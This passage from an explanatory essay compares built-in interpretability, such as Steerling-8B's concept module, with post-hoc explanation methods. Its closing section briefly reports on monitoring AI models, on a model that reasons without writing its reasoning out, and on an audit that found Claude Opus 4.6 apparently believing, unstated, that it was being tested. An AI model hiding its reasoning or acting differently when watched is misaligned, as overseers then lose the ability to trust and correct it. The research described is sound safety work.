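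loss = a · Cᵅ,

where C is the amount of computation. They conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the cost doesn't grow with scale. For models that write from left to right, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 13% and 15%, respectively. For models like Steerling-8B, the figures are about 11% and 15%.

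The module appears to make scaling more effective, but Madsen and colleagues suggest that this is because a huge list of concepts burdens the smallest models and the burden fades as models grow. This is plausible, and if so, the exponents mostly measure how that burden fades. They also measure how fast loss falls, not how high it is, so they don't show how much worse a model with the module is at a given size.

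The experiments are also limited in the range of compute they cover. The target budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about a fiftyfold range, although the paper describes it as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest budget. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models with the module. This is encouraging for planning larger models of this kind, but it doesn't show how well Steerling-8B would have done without the module.

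In a small experiment, the researchers imposed a strict bottleneck on a model with about a billion parameters by removing the residual, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The model's ability fell enough that they kept the residual.

### What "within 10%" leaves open

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the averages over seven tests for models without instruction training:

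| Model | Average | Average without grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or 11%, behind, which fits the claim. But it is 23% behind the best of them. It beats the two weakest, but it is last if we leave out one test of grade-school maths, for which Guide Labs had added maths to the second stage of training.

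Expressing one model's score as a percentage of another's also makes the gap look smaller, because guessing earns points. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, guessing scores 25%. Steerling-8B scores 46.4% and LLaMA3 scores 65.4%, so Steerling-8B's margin over guessing is about half of LLaMA3's.

The gap is wider after instruction training. Steerling-8B then averages 33.6 on six tests, 26% below the 45.4 average of the five models it is compared with, and it beats only LLaMA2.

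None of these differences measures how much the concept module lowers scores. The other models differ from Steerling-8B in training data, amount of computation and, in most cases, how they generate text. Steerling-8B's first training stage also masked too many words, a problem unrelated to concepts that Madsen and colleagues blame for a decline in its MMLU score. Much of the gap could come from Steerling-8B having less computation, and the module might lower scores by almost nothing or by several points. Comparing it with an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without the module would isolate the module's effect.

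Guide Labs tested the effect of the steering phases by comparing two otherwise identical runs. The run with these phases scored 38.4% on MMLU and 41.5% on grade-school maths, and the run without them scored 37.0% and 43.1%. Teaching the model to respond to steering therefore seems to have little effect on performance. Both runs contained the concept module, so the comparison doesn't measure that module's effect.

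### A theory with no trade-off

A stronger claim comes from Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their theory starts from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and sets three conditions:

- The model and the user should agree on what each concept means. If a change to an object makes it larger in the user's judgement, it should also raise the model's score for "size".
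- The output should depend only on the concepts, so that changing anything else, such as the background of a photograph, leaves it the same.
- The model should combine concepts only in ways that the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions is precise but useless to a person.

Developers can add a penalty to the training loss for violating these conditions, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. They can also build an architecture that can't violate the conditions. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models designed this way matched equivalent ordinary models.

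The claim is more believable for tasks where a short list of concepts determines the correct answer, because a strict bottleneck can then be perfectly accurate. When the list isn't enough, as with the crows and ravens, the model must either get some answers wrong or use information outside the list, which breaks the second condition. The theory deals with this by shielding the interpretable part of a model from a residual, so in practice it again matters how much of each answer comes from the residual. The claim isn't entirely independent of Steerling-8B, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper.

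### The costs side by side

| Method | What it changes | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict concept bottleneck | Computes the answer from named concepts alone | Labels for every concept; errors where the concepts leave out something useful | Classifiers far smaller than Steerling-8B |
| Post-hoc concept layer | Replaces the last step of a frozen network | Information outside the concept directions, unless a correction restores it | Image classifiers |
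| Codebook features | Replaces activation vectors with a few learned ones | Further training; less information between layers | Fairly small language models |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Sets up to 99.9% of weights to zero | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Bridges | Leaves the dense model alone and trains a sparse one to match it | Training the sparse model | A four-layer transformer |
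| Steerling-8B | Adds a concept module and trains the model from the start | 4% of parameters and labels for 11 billion passages; effect on ability at full size unknown | 8 billion parameters |

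## Is an explanation found afterwards as trustworthy as one built in?

Built-in interpretability is worth its drawbacks if its explanations deserve more trust than clusters found in a finished network. Critics of post-hoc methods argue that they do, because a separate explanation is bound to be wrong somewhere and because nothing in ordinary training makes a network compute with anything people can name. Both arguments are strong against some post-hoc methods and weak against others.

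### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong about the model on some inputs. For decisions about parole or medical treatment, Rudin therefore wants developers to use a model that people can read.

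By an explanation, Rudin means a surrogate, a second model that copies most of the first one's answers. Exact affine pieces don't fit this argument. The formula for one linear region is much smaller than the network, but it exactly reproduces the network's output on every input in that region. The complete list of regions does equal the network as a function, as Rudin's argument requires. Rudin adds that the original model would then be interpretable, but this doesn't follow, because the digit classifiers with nearly one region per image have a perfect explanation of this kind that nobody can read.

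An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. If a researcher reports that removing a certain direction lowers a network's "cat" score by 3 on a set of photographs, the report stays true even if twenty other directions matter as well. A surrogate, by contrast, gives an answer for every input, including those where it disagrees with the network. Cluster descriptions can be as limited as the researcher's report, but "the network recognises cats by their ears" goes far beyond what a single measurement shows.

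Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, goes further and accepts explanations that are partly false. Scientists often learn from simplified models, and Oh argues that they can also learn from approximate explanations of networks, provided the limits are stated and the explanations survive empirical tests. The comparison is only partly fair, because a physicist who ignores friction usually has a good idea of how large the resulting error is, whereas the error in a cluster description is unknown until somebody measures it.

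Rudin also argues that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and since nobody knows which ones, nobody can trust any of them. Anyone with access to the network can partly solve this by running both models on each case and checking whether they agree. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree agreed with its network on 94.1% of patients, so a doctor could ignore the tree for the other 5.9%. But the doctor still wouldn't know whether the tree and the network agree for the same reasons.

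Rudin's example of this problem is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. This could happen if, for example, a model's score were just the number of previous arrests, and everyone in group A had four arrests and everyone in group B had one. The rule "1, plus 3 for group A" would then reproduce every score without using arrests.

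An intervention that changes the group on a record but not the arrests exposes the false rule, because the rule predicts that the model's score will change by 3 and it stays the same. The owner of a proprietary system can refuse outsiders the access this test requires, but researchers studying a frozen network already have it.

### Would a readable model do just as well?

Rudin calls it a myth that choosing a readable model necessarily means giving up accuracy. For example, three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The simpler model also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

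Interpretability can raise accuracy, as it did in Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data. Fixing these faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

The Boolean task that Picchiotti and Gori gave their network is another case where a readable model would have been enough. Gao and colleagues describe generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature, and an extension that adds terms for pairs of features. The plain version can't solve the task, because v₃ decides whether v₁ or v₂ matters. With pairs, the exact answer is

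t = v₂ + v₁v₃ − v₂v₃.

Anyone can check this formula by hand, and it needs no clusters.

All three examples have a small number of meaningful features. A photograph has thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. For language models, the known interpretable alternatives have much larger drawbacks. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. Rudin's advice is therefore convincing for a bank or a parole board, but it leaves the user of a large language model without a replacement.

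### Five conditions for a trustworthy explanation

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trace the trouble back to training. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions and nothing else. It doesn't ask for internal variables that correspond to meaningful units, or for a sensible response when part of the input is missing. Post-hoc methods then look for structure that nobody asked the network to have. Madsen and colleagues accept that these methods can succeed in particular cases, but object that nothing guarantees it. They set five conditions for an explanation that does come with a guarantee:

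1. **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it, within a stated tolerance.
3. **Validity:** training has prepared the network for the altered states that the interventions create.
4. **Interpretation:** the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports what is left over.

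Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network computes the "cat" score as ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 5). K-means gives a cat cluster with centroid (4, 1) and a dog cluster with centroid (1, 1). A photograph with activations (3, 2) belongs to the cat cluster and gets a cat score of 3.

The cluster fails the nativeness test because the later layers use the numbers 3 and 2 and never receive the label "cat cluster". Passing would require changing the network, for instance by adding a codebook that replaces each vector with the centroid of its cluster.

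Whether the explanation agrees with the network depends on how researchers measure agreement. The cat and dog centroids score 4 and 0, so moving the photograph from cat to dog should lower its score by 4. The move actually changes its vector from (3, 2) to (0, 2), which lowers its score from 3 to 0. The prediction is off by 1, which is within a tolerance of 1 but not 0.5. With a frozen network, researchers can repeat this comparison on thousands of inputs.

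The answer on validity depends on which of Madsen and colleagues' wordings applies. Their general definition requires that the network was trained on the altered states or specifically regularised for them, and nobody trained this network on shifted vectors. But for edits to concepts, they accept any values within the range seen on real inputs. If h₁ runs from 0 to 5 and h₂ from 0 to 3 on real photographs, (0, 2) passes this looser test even if no photograph produces that combination.

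The cluster meets the fourth condition if people can use the label "cat" to predict which new photographs will join it and which won't, regardless of when somebody found it. A concept trained into a model can fail the same test. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, a case of concept leakage. Such a variable can satisfy the first three conditions and still mislead people who read its label.

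One can measure coverage by replacing the photograph's vector with its centroid. The score is then 4, whereas the network gives 3, so the cluster contributes 4 and the remainder is −1. Using absolute values, the cluster accounts for 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the score. Lu and colleagues did a similar check by replacing hidden values with cluster averages.

Nativeness is therefore the only criterion that a k-means cluster must fail. Nativeness adds assurance about untested interventions. If a concept module's contributions simply add up, the effect of editing a concept on the score can be predicted exactly for every input, without an experiment. Predictions based on a cluster can be trusted only over the range of inputs where someone has checked them. But the module's guarantee covers only the arithmetic, and the meaning of each concept still needs testing in either kind of model.

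Madsen and colleagues also overstate one piece of evidence against post-hoc tools when they cite Korznikov and colleagues as showing that random sparse autoencoders match trained ones.

### Does ordinary training leave anything readable?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes the premise that ordinary training has no reason to produce readable variables. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons are native by definition, so explanations in terms of them would meet the first condition without any change to training.

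In Cammarata's work on image classifiers, researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, from 2014. After architectural changes meant only to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. If this holds up, better engineering can make networks easier to interpret as a by-product, and some of the difficulty that clustering tries to get around is a defect of older networks.

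Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The models, tools and standards all changed between the two estimates, so the jump to 90% is weak evidence that networks became easier to interpret. A neuron with an obvious job may also contribute little to a given answer, and testing that requires interventions.

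Goodfire's companion study bears on this second doubt. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, according to the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Someone who studies the strong activations therefore sees most of what matters for ordinary text. testingthewaters welcomes the findings but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether they apply to models with unpublished architectures.

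### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Madsen and colleagues also object that two equally accurate models can work differently, so an explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. This objection would apply even if post-hoc explanations were faithful.

Take the two formulas used earlier to show how correlated inputs mislead, and suppose they are a bank's credit models:

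Model A: x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5

Model B: 3x₁ + x₂ − 3.5

Models A and B give the same score to every past applicant, because x₁ was always one more than x₂. An applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 scores 3.5 on both, and the bank requires 5. An accurate explanation of model A would show that raising x₂ to 1.5 brings the score to exactly 5. If the bank has switched to model B by the time the applicant returns, the new score is 4.

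The problem for the applicant is real, but the explanation of model A was correct. A faithful explanation has to change when the model does, so multiplicity across models is no evidence that post-hoc methods misdescribe the one they study. It is a good reason not to treat the explanation as a fact about creditworthiness. (A single network can also have several explanations, which is a separate difficulty and the one Méloux and colleagues demonstrated.)

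Madsen and colleagues propose a fixed interface, in which every training run uses the same list of concepts and adds up their contributions in the same way. This makes models easier to compare than clustering does, because an analyst with clusters from two runs first has to work out which ones correspond. But it doesn't make the explanations agree. If x₁ and x₂ were named concepts, models A and B would both be readable and share a vocabulary, but the applicant would still get different advice from each.

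Multiplicity also supports Rudin's argument. If many models predict equally well, at least one is more likely to be simple enough to read, as with the three rules that matched COMPAS's accuracy.

### Do approximate explanations help people?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. It points out that human experts' explanations often don't match the mental process behind their judgments either, yet people rely on them. Its main evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Teams of radiologists and an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted regions of the image that influenced its prediction. The highlighting made the radiologists more likely to follow correct predictions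 and to overrule wrong ones.

This is strong evidence that the explanations are useful in a task where a three-rule model is unlikely to work, but weak evidence that they are faithful, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would help users in the same way. Wang and Yin's study, which Hatherley and colleagues also cite, is more relevant to understanding the model, because explanations helped people predict how the model's output would change with the input.

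Hatherley and colleagues also report less favourable evidence. In one experiment, people reported about as much trust in response to empty explanations as to real ones. In another, explanations made people more inclined to accept a machine's answer without checking it, and in a third, teams did worse with explanations than without them. So we can't assume the benefit in the X-ray study would extend to a different task or kind of explanation. Anyone who plans to show cluster descriptions to doctors would have to test them in a trial.

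Oh adds that finding explanations that are both easy to interpret and faithful to the model is typically NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. The difficulty lies in achieving both at once, since the affine formula for a region is exact and easy to compute but not short. Hardness in the worst case doesn't rule out a good explanation for a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues give a more direct warning by proving that popular methods for scoring input features can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Methods designed for a specific question did much better.

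A fair comparison of the two approaches would train an ordinary model and one with built-in explanations on the same data, explain both, and ask people to predict each model's answers on new inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's comparison of two story models meets part of this standard. On their strict test, reliable descriptions were more common for the sparse model's weights than for the dense model's. That favours changing the training, but a language model wrote the descriptions after training, so the sparse model also needed explaining afterwards. The test also did not measure whether people understood either model.

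### What leading laboratories now do

Companies already using a large model can't wait for an interpretable replacement. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and turning internal activity into text has been more tractable.

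Part of the reason is urgency. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so checking the reasoning it does write may catch fewer faults. The company also has to investigate why its models have misbehaved in real incidents. It has to examine the model that misbehaved, because a more readable model trained for the purpose might have acted differently and for different reasons.

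Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one of these text tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or readable, so the text needs checking just as a cluster's label does.

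The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model seemed to believe, without saying so, that someone was testing it. They supported these findings with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. These checks are much better evidence than readable text alone. Lindsey still considers such tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence, although Anthropic already runs monitors based on them.

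Clustering plays a small part in a new version of the Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool. The lens reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers using an average of how the output responds to small changes in activity. Some positions in the text give very noisy responses that distort the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activation vectors and calculate a separate average for each cluster. Learned weights then combine these averages, mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, which they describe as preliminary, the new version brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The usual worries about labels don't arise because nobody has to name the clusters.

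Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both companies chose what they expect to be useful soon, which doesn't prove that complete explanations are impossible. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations with different trade-offs, and list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

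### Choosing between them

A readable model should be the default when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful measurements and the output affects someone who may want to contest it, such as a defendant or a loan applicant. Developers can also train a network and compare the accuracy of the two. If the difference is around 1%, as it was for the electrical grid, there is little reason to choose the network and then argue about how to explain it.

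Post-hoc methods are the better choice for questions about a model that already exists, especially after an incident. They are also better suited to finding unexpected faults, because a concept bottleneck is limited to the concepts someone listed in advance. Clustering the heatmaps of a horse classifier revealed a photographer's tag in the corner of images, which few people would have thought to list. Clustering is fast enough to try early in such a search, but any decision based on a cluster should wait for an intervention.

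Developers training a new large model can combine built-in and post-hoc explanations. Built-in concepts make sense for a few properties that the developers know they will want to monitor or edit, provided they can label those properties and have the resources to train a control model to measure any loss in performance. The rest of the network, including the layers that compute the concepts, will still need post-hoc study.

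Scientists who use a network to learn about a disease or a material care more about what they are studying than about the network. A cluster of patients with similar activation vectors can be valuable to them even if the network makes little use of it, as long as they treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new patients.
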